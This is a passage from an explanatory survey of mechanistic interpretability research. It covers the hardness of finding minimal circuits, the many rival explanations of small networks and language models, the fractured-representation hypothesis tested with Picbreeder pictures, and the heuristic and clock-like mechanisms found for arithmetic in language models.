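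The last row of the table lists a practical alternative. Put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The output is right when all the neurons are present and, in any interesting case, wrong when none are, so at some point removing one more neuron must make it wrong. We can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The result is a sufficient circuit with one neuron that it needs, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automatic methods, which remove one component at a time if the behaviour barely changes, are well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find the smallest circuit.

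In a later reply, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) asked when such a search can guarantee more. One of their examples shows how it gets stuck. Three on/off components hold x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output equals x₂. Removing any single component makes the output wrong for some inputs, so a search that tests one removal at a time stops with all three, even though removing both copies of x₁ together would leave a smaller circuit that is always correct.

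This can't happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues proved that, in that case, the one-at-a-time search ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. They also described a test of circuits that guarantees, under certain conditions, that adding components never breaks a working circuit. A smaller circuit might still exist elsewhere in the network, so they searched for one using solvers for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. These solvers often succeed in practice, even though they can be very slow in the worst case.

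Hadad and colleagues tried their methods on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the ordinary search took 0.3 seconds, but only 19% of the circuits it found stayed close to the network's output under every small change to the input. The search with a guarantee reached 100%, but it took ten minutes and its circuits had about 16 neurons instead of 13. For small colour photographs, it took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. They acknowledge that the software that checks these guarantees can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

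### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even when a search finds an explanation, it may not be the only one that passes the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

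They first ran every circuit on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. For example, a neuron might have a value of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.2 as "on", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 0.6. Each choice affects how we can read the next layer, so the possibilities multiply. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 each.

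Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The network's output had to change exactly as the algorithm's did when they swapped the corresponding intermediate results. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

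How much do such explanations really disagree? A blog post about the study, *Paper Spotlight*, gives an XOR network with three hidden neurons: h₁ copies x₁, h₂ copies x₂, and h₃ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is on when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is above ½. We can group this sum in two ways:

| Inputs | h₁ − h₃ | h₂ − h₃ | 1 − h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
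| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the first reading, the network computes "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and the output neuron is an OR gate. On the second, it computes "not both" and "at least one", and the output neuron is an AND gate. The post concludes that which reading is true depends on which building blocks a person prefers. But both readings describe the same arithmetic and lead to the same prediction about what happens when someone switches off a neuron, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Explanations that place the computation in different neurons differ more, because they imply different places to intervene.

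The number of explanations grew steeply with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. When they trained a network of fixed size on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell until there were four gates and then levelled off, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Size and capability therefore had opposite effects in these tiny networks, but a real model usually gains both together.

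If a network contains many sufficient circuits, a search is more likely to find one. Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as a kind of structure that could make real networks easier to search than the worst case. Having many explanations adds work later, when researchers must decide which to believe.

Méloux and colleagues considered several ways to choose among competing explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. A stricter rule would require researchers to account for everything in the network and show that any part they leave out has no effect. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several independent kinds of test. Or they could accept more than one explanation, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian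 versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can deliberately search for different circuits that do the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) found one circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The task was to choose between two names in a sentence. For example, if Mary and John went to a shop and John gave someone a drink, that person was Mary. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every example right when it ran alone. The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections, and for each of the three they could find another good circuit without it.

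Chen and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms coexist in normal operation, but their own results leave this uncertain. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 connections the two circuits share, or it works only when the rest of the model is disabled. A search through tens of thousands of connections can also find a circuit that does the task but that the full model never uses.

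Two circuits that look different may also be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for a copying task, taken from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits found with rare words had different connections from those found with common words, and even repeated searches with the same kind of words gave different results. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of word also helped with the other kinds. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The circuits differ largely because the search method has to choose among interchangeable connections. Conversely, a single circuit that passes the usual tests can combine different mechanisms that a model uses on different examples of one task, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery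 for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

The size of a circuit's components also affects how consistent and task-specific the circuit is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers five models, reports that circuits made of large components recur from example to example but overlap heavily between tasks. It also reports that circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change from one example to the next.

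Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, took 12 neurons at a time in real language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. One question asked for the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. The correct answer is Scar, but copying in 12 activations from a question about the main character made the model answer "Simba". On questions like this, copying only a few of the 12 was often enough to reverse the model's preference. In 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was more sure. If this pattern holds up, more capable models might have fewer competing explanations for the things they know well, but Yavuz chose the dividing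 line between less and more sure after seeing some of the results.

An extra test can eliminate some candidate explanations. In a smaller model, setting 12 neurons to zero cut its preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the selected neurons their values from questions about other countries, almost nothing changed. This ruled out the explanation suggested by the first test, that the neurons held part of the model's knowledge of capitals. They were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question.

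### Do the proofs apply to trained networks?

A proof of NP-hardness covers all possible networks, including ones built to encode a clique problem, and training might never produce anything like those. Adolfi and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis is the right place to start when so little is known about the structure of real networks. They add that the evidence so far suggests real networks lack structure that would make circuits easier to find, since existing methods disagree with one another and often find circuits that fail further tests. This evidence is weak, because poor methods would give the same results even on easy problems.

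Under standard assumptions, they also ruled out fast methods that are right in all but a small number of cases. But those cases are still counted among all possible networks, and trained networks could be a tiny and unusual share of them.

Yavuz's measurements suggest that some real cases are milder. Adding up the effects of single neurons, with some scaling, accounted for 84–90% of the variation in the effects of whole subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a clearly larger or smaller effect together than separately. In such a group, something close to sorting neurons by their individual effects would find a small circuit, whereas the clique network depends entirely on combinations. However, Yavuz selected neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, and so could easily have missed neurons that matter only together.

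Researchers may not need the smallest circuit. The three-connection circuit in GPT-2 explains little about how the whole model normally chooses a name, and a larger circuit could be more informative. For safety, a guarantee about one dangerous behaviour might be enough, although a guarantee for every input falls in the harder column of the table. Engineers can also avoid some of these questions by restricting a network's design or training it to use few connections.

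For the same reasons, the proofs don't show that larger models are harder to interpret. They show how the worst-case running time grows with the number of neurons, not how long the search would take for any particular model. A model with ten times as many neurons could be easier to search if its circuits are more separate or more redundant. If the usual beliefs about NP are right, the proofs do rule out a fast automatic tool that finds the smallest circuit in every network.

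## The spaghetti-code hypothesis and the skull experiment (2025–2026)

The hardness proofs cover every possible network, including many that training would never produce. Kumar and colleagues ask what kind of networks training does produce, and suspect that they are usually messier than the task requires. They use the term "representational optimism" for the opposite view, that good internal representations emerge on their own as developers add data and computing power. The paper appeared in May 2025. A revision in October 2026 kept the argument and mainly credited a 2021 thesis by Silvan Büdenbender with a conversion method used in the experiment.

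### One concept in several pieces

According to the hypothesis, a network trained towards a fixed goal tends to develop a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network stores one concept as disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. "Entangled" means that these pieces interfere with unrelated concepts. If a model counted bricks with one mechanism and apples with another, its concept of counting would be fractured. If the kind of object also affected the total, counting would be entangled with it. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, in which the network represents each concept once and keeps it separate from the others. Kumar and colleagues accept that real networks may never fully reach this ideal.

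A face with two eyes shows what fracture looks like. Let x be the position along a horizontal line, with 0 in the middle, and let bump(u) be a function that is 1 at u = 0 and falls to 0 once u is 0.2 away. Two formulas for the brightness along the line are

unified: bump(|x| − 0.5)

fractured: bump(x − 0.5) + bump(x + 0.5)

Both formulas put one eye at 0.5 and the other at −0.5, and they agree at every other point. Changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the unified formula moves both eyes outwards. The fractured formula contains 0.5 twice, so changing one instance moves only one eye. The mixed copier, whose hidden neurons each blend both inputs, is an example of entanglement.

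Kumar and colleagues make the comparison with spaghetti code themselves. They use the term in its looser modern sense, for code that has an "if" statement for every case and slightly different copies of the same logic pasted into different files. A unified factored representation is more like clean software, which defines each function once and reuses it.

They expect fracture to damage a network's abilities. If a model does arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, a better method learned in calculus will not help it in physics. The damage should be worst where training data are thin, because a general principle that the network applies only in familiar contexts is no use in a new one. Fracture would also make interpretability more work, since someone who had explained how a model adds in one context would have to start again in the next.

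Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fractured and entangled circuits. But the toy models of 2022 developed superposition because it lowered their loss when features were rare, so superposition can be explained without assuming that the network is badly organised.

### A skull from two networks

The experiment uses networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows everything the network does. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display its complete behaviour as a picture too. Nobody could do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

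The tidy network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The software then mutated and recombined the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Users could publish a picture, and others could continue from it. Most users had no fixed target, so someone whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could start selecting for teapots.

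The algorithm behind the site, NEAT, starts with small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. It also chooses each neuron's function from a list that includes the sine and the Gaussian, 2exp(−x²) − 1. The Gaussian has the same value at x and −x, so a single neuron that applies it to the horizontal position creates a symmetric pattern that later neurons can build on.

One of the pictures people bred was a skull. Kumar and colleagues tried to train the network that drew it by gradient descent, starting from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck. The network's connections were sparse and jumped between distant parts, so they converted it into ordinary layers. They sorted the neurons so that each came after the neurons it depended on, and wherever a connection skipped a layer they added a neuron that passed the value along unchanged. The converted network performs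 exactly the same computation. They then gave the layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 256 × 256 pixels. The trained network's skull looks identical to the bred one.

The bred network contains only 24 distinct patterns, because its other neurons repeat earlier ones. Left-right symmetry appears early and persists. Some neurons correspond to the shape of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, including fine, irregular ones that look nothing like a skull, and it doesn't seem to represent the two sides as symmetric until the output, after 12 layers. Emerging Scholars (2025) describes the trained network as building the picture from skull-like images that happen to add up to the target.

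Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens, another makes the skull wink, and most changes preserve the skull's symmetry. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and nearly always breaks its symmetry. They found similar differences for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, while weights in the trained one that change the size of the fruit also change the stem. The paper shows examples selected to present both networks at their best, but the full set is public.

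The two skull networks have the same architecture and produce the same picture, so neither size nor capability can explain why one is easier to interpret. The bred network clearly takes less effort to explain, although the experiment doesn't quantify the difference.

### Axes, activation functions and the order of learning

The mixed copier looks muddled unless it is viewed along the right axes, and the same might be true of the trained skull. To check, Kumar and colleagues redrew its patterns along the principal components of each layer, the perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most. This made the patterns look slightly better organised, but nothing like those in the bred network.

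Principal components aren't always the right axes. In the mixed copier, if the two inputs vary equally and independently, so do the hidden neurons, and no direction stands out. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a test meant to work for any choice of axes. They shifted a random column of a weight matrix in a random direction, which is like changing a single weight after a random rotation. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained skull still lost its shape.

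This test does not quite eliminate the problem, because each column belongs to one neuron. In the plain copier's output layer, the effect of shifting the first column depends only on x₁. In the mixed copier, it depends on x₁ + x₂, even though the copiers differ only in their choice of axes. Rotations also can't separate features in superposition.

For symmetry, though, there is a stronger reply, because any weighted sum of symmetric pictures is symmetric. If the patterns along one set of a layer's axes were all symmetric, the patterns along every other set would be too, including those of the individual neurons. So looking along the wrong axes can't by itself explain the asymmetric neurons in the trained network. A layer might still contain a symmetric skull in some directions and clutter in the rest.

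Kumar and colleagues also trained networks on all three pictures using only ReLU, since modern networks mostly use ReLU or something similar, rather than the original mixture of sines and Gaussians. They found the same kind of disorder. The hidden neurons of the ReLU skull show skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns, which cancel out in the output. The disorder therefore doesn't depend on unusual functions. But there is no bred ReLU skull for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether breeding would have avoided the disorder without a symmetric function on the list.

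Kumar and colleagues mostly blame the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth emerged before anything like a skull. Later networks inherited both. The gradient descent network trained directly on the finished picture and learned the two sides separately. Language models may have a similar problem because they see arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has a good general method for arithmetic, so it may develop a makeshift one just for calculus.

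A better order of training material might help, but Kumar and colleagues doubt that people could work one out for everything a language model reads, down to whether it should learn about toasters before ovens. They also note that people can ignore material they aren't ready for and later reorganise what they know, for example when they realise that two maps show the same place.

If order is the cause, the problem may not be specific to gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, fixed pictures to match without human selection. The resulting networks had far more neurons and connections than the originals that people had bred. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

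The shape of the network matters too. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) returned to the Picbreeder pictures in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They reported that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. The skull experiment couldn't have revealed this because it used one architecture per picture, taken from the bred network.

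### What one picture can show

The skull differs from most training tasks because the data specify the right answer for every possible input. The network trains on all 65,536 pixels at every step, so it gains nothing from learning that the two sides match. A language model can't memorise every sentence it might encounter, so it can benefit from reusing what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. It might learn that skulls are symmetric, or it might just accumulate more fractured pieces while its loss improved. They leave the experiment to future work.

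The conversion into layers also gave the trained network many connections that the bred one never had, and the loss didn't favor leaving them unused. The written and trained Breakout networks differ in the same way. Some of the clutter in the trained skull network may therefore come from its extra connections.

A more serious difficulty is that Picbreeder selected for almost exactly what the weight test measures. Its users chose among mutated offspring. A network whose picture was wrecked by most mutations gave them few good options, while one whose mutations opened a mouth or widened a wing gave them many. Over many generations, this favours networks whose weights control things people recognise. Changing one weight by hand is much like a mutation, and the trained network was never selected for how it responds to mutations. Kumar and colleagues know about this effect, which researchers call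 the evolution of evolvability, and regard it as a virtue of open-ended search.

The skull is also one of the notable successes among the site's thousands of interesting pictures. The comparison therefore shows that a tidy network for the skull exists and that ordinary training missed it, but not how tidy a typical network could be or whether tidy networks exist for less regular tasks. The formulas for the eyes raise a further doubt, because which one is better depends on the next change. The unified formula is better for widening the face, but the fractured one is better for moving a single eye.

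Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) tested the role of human choice by rebuilding Picbreeder with AI models that look at the pictures and choose among them. One run produced something like a skull, though much cruder than the original. When they varied the weights of the network behind it, they found it far less fractured than the gradient-descent skull network, but it had no neat controls for opening a mouth or an eye. Gradual growth without a fixed target may therefore account for some of the order, and human taste for the rest. But this is a single network, and a cruder picture may be easier to represent tidily.

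### From the skull to language models

Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in language models by asking for the same operation in two contexts. They told GPT-3 they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things that made. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They call this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for office supplies and for animals.

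The evidence is weaker than that, because a model with a single procedure for adding would make the same mistake if it misread one of the numbers when the objects were animals. That would be entanglement but not fracture, and we can't tell the two apart from the answers alone.

In April 2025, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh items in a sequence and leave the others unchanged. It succeeded in all three trials with numbers and failed in all three with the words "I am coming for tomorrow that way", each time also changing "am" to "are" or "were". Replacing "I" leaves "am" without a subject that fits it, so following the instruction produces bad grammar, a problem that lists of numbers don't have. Kumar and colleagues read the mistake as a sign that grammar interferes with following instructions, which is plausible, but the mistake is not much evidence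 that the model has two separate procedures for replacing items.

In their third example, they asked GPT-4o for a picture of a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and it succeeded every time. When they asked for an ape instead, it failed in all three of the pictures they show, in a different way each time. This is better evidence, because only one word of the request changed and the model clearly could add a thumb to a hand. But the model might have a general idea of an extra thumb and still fail because it draws ape hands badly.

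The paper also cites studies that looked inside models trained on the board game Othello and on arithmetic, and found collections of rules of thumb. This evidence bears more directly on the hypothesis than odd answers do.

GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may have unified its methods of adding, or it may have covered more cases while remaining fractured underneath, like the network trained to draw the skull, whose output is perfect at every pixel. But if failures count as evidence of fracture and successes don't count against it, no amount of good behaviour can refute the hypothesis, which makes it very hard to test from the outside whether fracture persists in larger models.

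The hypothesis can still be tested by examining a network's internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates it as a gap between two kinds of equivalence. Two networks can behave the same in everything we observe and still behave differently when someone intervenes in them, as the copiers do when a neuron is off. For a language model, researchers could find the components that add pencils and ablate them. If the model can then no longer add chickens either, it was probably using one procedure for both. If it still adds chickens as well as before, it probably has at least two. Other components might take over after the ablation, so the result would need further checks, but a large model could clearly pass or fail this test.

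The hypothesis is therefore about particular concepts in particular models. It doesn't imply that interpretability gets steadily worse with size or capability. Kumar and colleagues expect concepts with plenty of data to have the best chance of becoming unified. They worry most about the frontiers of knowledge, where data will always be scarce.

### Rewarding activations that compress well

In November 2026, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) proposed a remedy that keeps gradient descent. The team included Lehman and Stanley, two of the original paper's four authors. They train a second network, called a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder, but unlike a sparse autoencoder, it compresses the main network's activations through a bottleneck of only a few numbers. Training also changes the main network so that its activations are easier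 to compress.

The main network's loss becomes

L = task loss + λ × average of (r − r̂)²

where r is a list of activations, r̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and λ sets how much compression matters. The method first rescales each neuron's activations to a standard mean and spread. Otherwise the network could reduce the error just by making its activations tiny.

This might encourage order because regular patterns take fewer numbers to describe. In a picture four pixels wide, a symmetric pattern has the form (a, b, b, a), so it fits through a bottleneck of two numbers, while an arbitrary pattern needs four. If most of the neurons are symmetric, the autoencoder can learn that form, and any neuron that departs from it adds to the loss. However, the form (a, b, a, b) would compress just as well. The method rewards neurons for sharing some simple form, but doesn't guarantee that a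 person would recognise it.

The autoencoder could also adapt to the irregular activations, which would remove the pressure on the main network. To prevent this, Sheppard and colleagues usually train the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best. The main network still has to reduce the error on all activations.

The list r can contain one neuron's activations on many inputs, or a whole layer's activations on one input. Sheppard and colleagues tried both on the Picbreeder butterfly. The neurons' patterns became more regular and more often symmetric than with ordinary training, though the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Results varied with the random starting weights, and poorly chosen settings gave bad pictures. The version that compresses one neuron at a time also produced many near-duplicate neurons, which look tidy but would be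 unnecessary in an ideal network.

### Faster grokking

Sheppard and colleagues used grokking for a numerical test. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and learns to solve unseen ones only much later. The task was division modulo 97, where x/y is the number z for which zy leaves the same remainder as x when divided by 97. For example, 5/2 = 51, because 51 × 2 = 102, which is 97 + 5. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and recorded when it first got at least 99% of the other half right.

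They ran each version eight times, with and without weight decay. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking and the number of successful runs. An attention link measures how strongly one position in the problem draws on another.

| What the autoencoder compresses | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 (8 of 8) | 1,255,000 (8 of 8) |
| One attention link, many problems | 8,000 (8 of 8) | 11,000 (6 of 8) |
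| One neuron, many problems | 48,000 (7 of 8) | No median (1 of 8) |
| A layer's attention links, one problem | 13,000 (8 of 8) | 16,000 (8 of 8) |
| A layer's neurons, one problem | 31,000 (8 of 8) | 66,000 (8 of 8) |

The best version grokked about 12 times faster than weight decay alone and about 114 times faster than training without either. But without weight decay, two of its eight runs had not grokked after 4 million steps, while all eight ordinary runs had. Compressing a layer's attention links took slightly longer but worked every time.

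Some of the improvement doesn't depend on the autoencoder learning anything. With weight decay, a fixed random autoencoder still cut the median to 41,000 steps for a layer's neurons and 33,000 for its attention links. Forcing activations through a bottleneck seems to help by itself in those cases, perhaps because it pushes the network to treat all problems alike. A trained autoencoder cut the medians further, to 31,000 and 13,000 steps. Training the autoencoder on all the activations was always slower than training it on the ones it reconstructed best.

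The comparison counts the transformer's training steps, but each step takes more computation with a second network to train. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the new method by trial and error, but kept weight decay at a value that made ordinary training grok reliably in about 100,000 steps. Ordinary training might have grokked sooner with other values.

Modular division also suits the method unusually well, because one rule covers every problem. Much of what a language model has to learn is more like the facts about balloons, which may have no common form. The most successful version needs a fixed slot for every possible problem, which is impossible for ordinary text. Even the layer-by-layer version, as Sheppard and colleagues built it, needs sequences of fixed length in which each position always has the same role. They have not yet tried the method on a large model.

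If it does work there, it would support Soares's guess that untangling a network would also make it more capable. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that training a network to be easier for another network to model might improve its abilities. But faster grokking is evidence that the network learned sooner, not a measure of how hard the result would be for a person to explain.

### Poor representations and alien ones

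Sheppard and colleagues think that fracture in language models may depend on how much data a topic has. Researchers have found regular patterns for counting, colours and the days of the week, all of which are common in text. By contrast, Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after rewording that kept the meaning. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to explain on familiar topics but still tangled on the newest ones. Its coverage could fall anyway, because it would know about more topics.

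They also criticise how researchers explain failures to interpret a network. When its activations make no sense, researchers tend to blame their tools or conclude that its concepts are alien. Sheppard and colleagues add the possibility that the network has learned a jumble of heuristics that has no neat description. They stress that an unreadable representation isn't necessarily a poor one, and that nobody has a theory good enough to tell unreadable representations that are poor from those that aren't.

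Better tools or more patient study might make an alien concept understandable, as Olah hoped for the concepts of AlphaGo Zero, but better tools would only produce a more accurate description of a jumble. Anyone who wanted a short explanation would have to train the network differently. Researchers can use ablation to find duplicate procedures for adding because they know what addition is and can test for it in both contexts. With an alien concept, they might not realise that two pieces of a network were doing the same job.

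## Rules of thumb and regular structure found inside language models (2023–2026)

A model's wrong answer about chickens doesn't show whether it has one procedure for addition or several. Researchers have learned more by studying the internals of models that answer correctly. Some of the mechanisms they found look like collections of ad hoc rules, while others are highly regular.

### Othello, one patch of the board at a time

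Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Researchers trained it on lists of moves from random Othello games, without ever showing it a board, until it could predict legal next moves. Linear probes on its activations can still classify each square with high accuracy as blank, the current player's, or the opponent's. When researchers edited the activations so that the probes reported a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board.

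In 2024 a team looked for the procedure the model uses to work out the state of the board and found many local rules. One rule was that if somebody plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct the error. The team's best guess was that the model uses only a collection of independent rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single short algorithm.

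The model seems to choose moves in a similar way. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Written out for every square on which a move can be played, this rule becomes 1,036 patterns, 15 to 18 per square. Neurons in just three of the model's eight layers, each responding to a few patterns around one square, covered about 75% of the patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one such neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5% on average.

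### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic in much the same way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those the model answered correctly. Then they reran each prompt, replacing one component's activation with its activation from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

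When the 8-billion-parameter Llama does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer. Nikankin and colleagues set everything outside this circuit to its average activation, and the model kept 96% of its performance. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a good result.

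Researchers plotted the activation of each important neuron against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when one of the numbers falls in a certain range. Together, such rules can single out one answer. For example, if one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, a second raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers from 140 to 165, only 158 is raised by all three.

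For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched a recognisable type of rule. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. The rules also accounted for most of the model's behaviour early in training, so they aren't left over from an early method that a better one replaced.

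The results were similar for the larger Llama, which has nearly nine times as many parameters but didn't learn a textbook algorithm either. Any one neuron is easy to describe, but a full account of subtraction takes thousands of such descriptions.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something in the nineties. The other uses only the last digits. A feature on that path becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

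Suppose the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the other path finds that the last digit is 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. Neither path carries a one, although Claude describes carrying the one when asked how it got the answer.

Together, the two paths give the right answer as long as the rough estimate is close enough. If the estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by ten. A child who forgets to carry makes the same mistake, so a list of wrong answers wouldn't be enough to tell whether the model was combining the two paths or carrying digits.

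The last-digit feature is active both when Claude does sums and when it predicts the year in a journal citation from the volume number, which involves the same addition. This counts against the idea that a model must learn to add separately in each context, at least for this feature.

### What a reworded prompt can reveal

Dong and colleagues measured an 18.3% drop in GPT-5's instruction-following when prompts were reworded. Sheppard and colleagues treat this drop as a sign of fracture but, as with the chickens, a single procedure that received corrupted input could produce the same drop.

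A bag of rules can produce nearly perfect behaviour. All the arithmetic that Nikankin and colleagues studied was correct, and Othello-GPT's first choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 moves.

### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood example of regular structure is in a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. It had learned by grokking to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours.

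An ordinary clock shows the method. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock at 150. Adding the hours means adding the angles, and 270 + 150 = 420, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Here that is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore uses several clocks whose hands move by different amounts per hour. Adding a second clock at 150 degrees per hour gives these scores for 9 + 5:

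| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with 30° per hour | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Clock with 150° per hour | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1. The real network used five clocks. It did worse when Nanda and colleagues removed the signal from one of them, and better when they removed everything except the five. A few lines of trigonometry thus explain how the network handles all 12,769 possible problems, though it performs only one task.

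The clocks also built up gradually, long before the sudden jump in accuracy. Sheppard and colleagues saw regular patterns emerge the same way in a network that learned division.

Rules of thumb and clocks may sometimes describe the same thing. Last digits repeat every ten numbers, so a neuron for answers that end in 8 responds to one point on a clock with ten hours. Someone who studied such neurons one by one would list ten rules and could miss that they form a circle. Nikankin and colleagues discuss earlier work that found wave-like features in models fine-tuned on arithmetic, and argue that these features are only part of a more complicated mechanism. The rules they found about ranges, for instance, don't repeat at regular intervals.

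### Loops, curves and surfaces

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, the first in a 2026 series of posts by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports many more shapes like this in language models. Numbers, weekdays and months form loops, and years in history lie along smooth curves. In image models, colours lie on surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. The series attributes these shapes to the data. January appears in contexts more like those of December and February than those of July, and a model trained to predict text learns the same arrangement.

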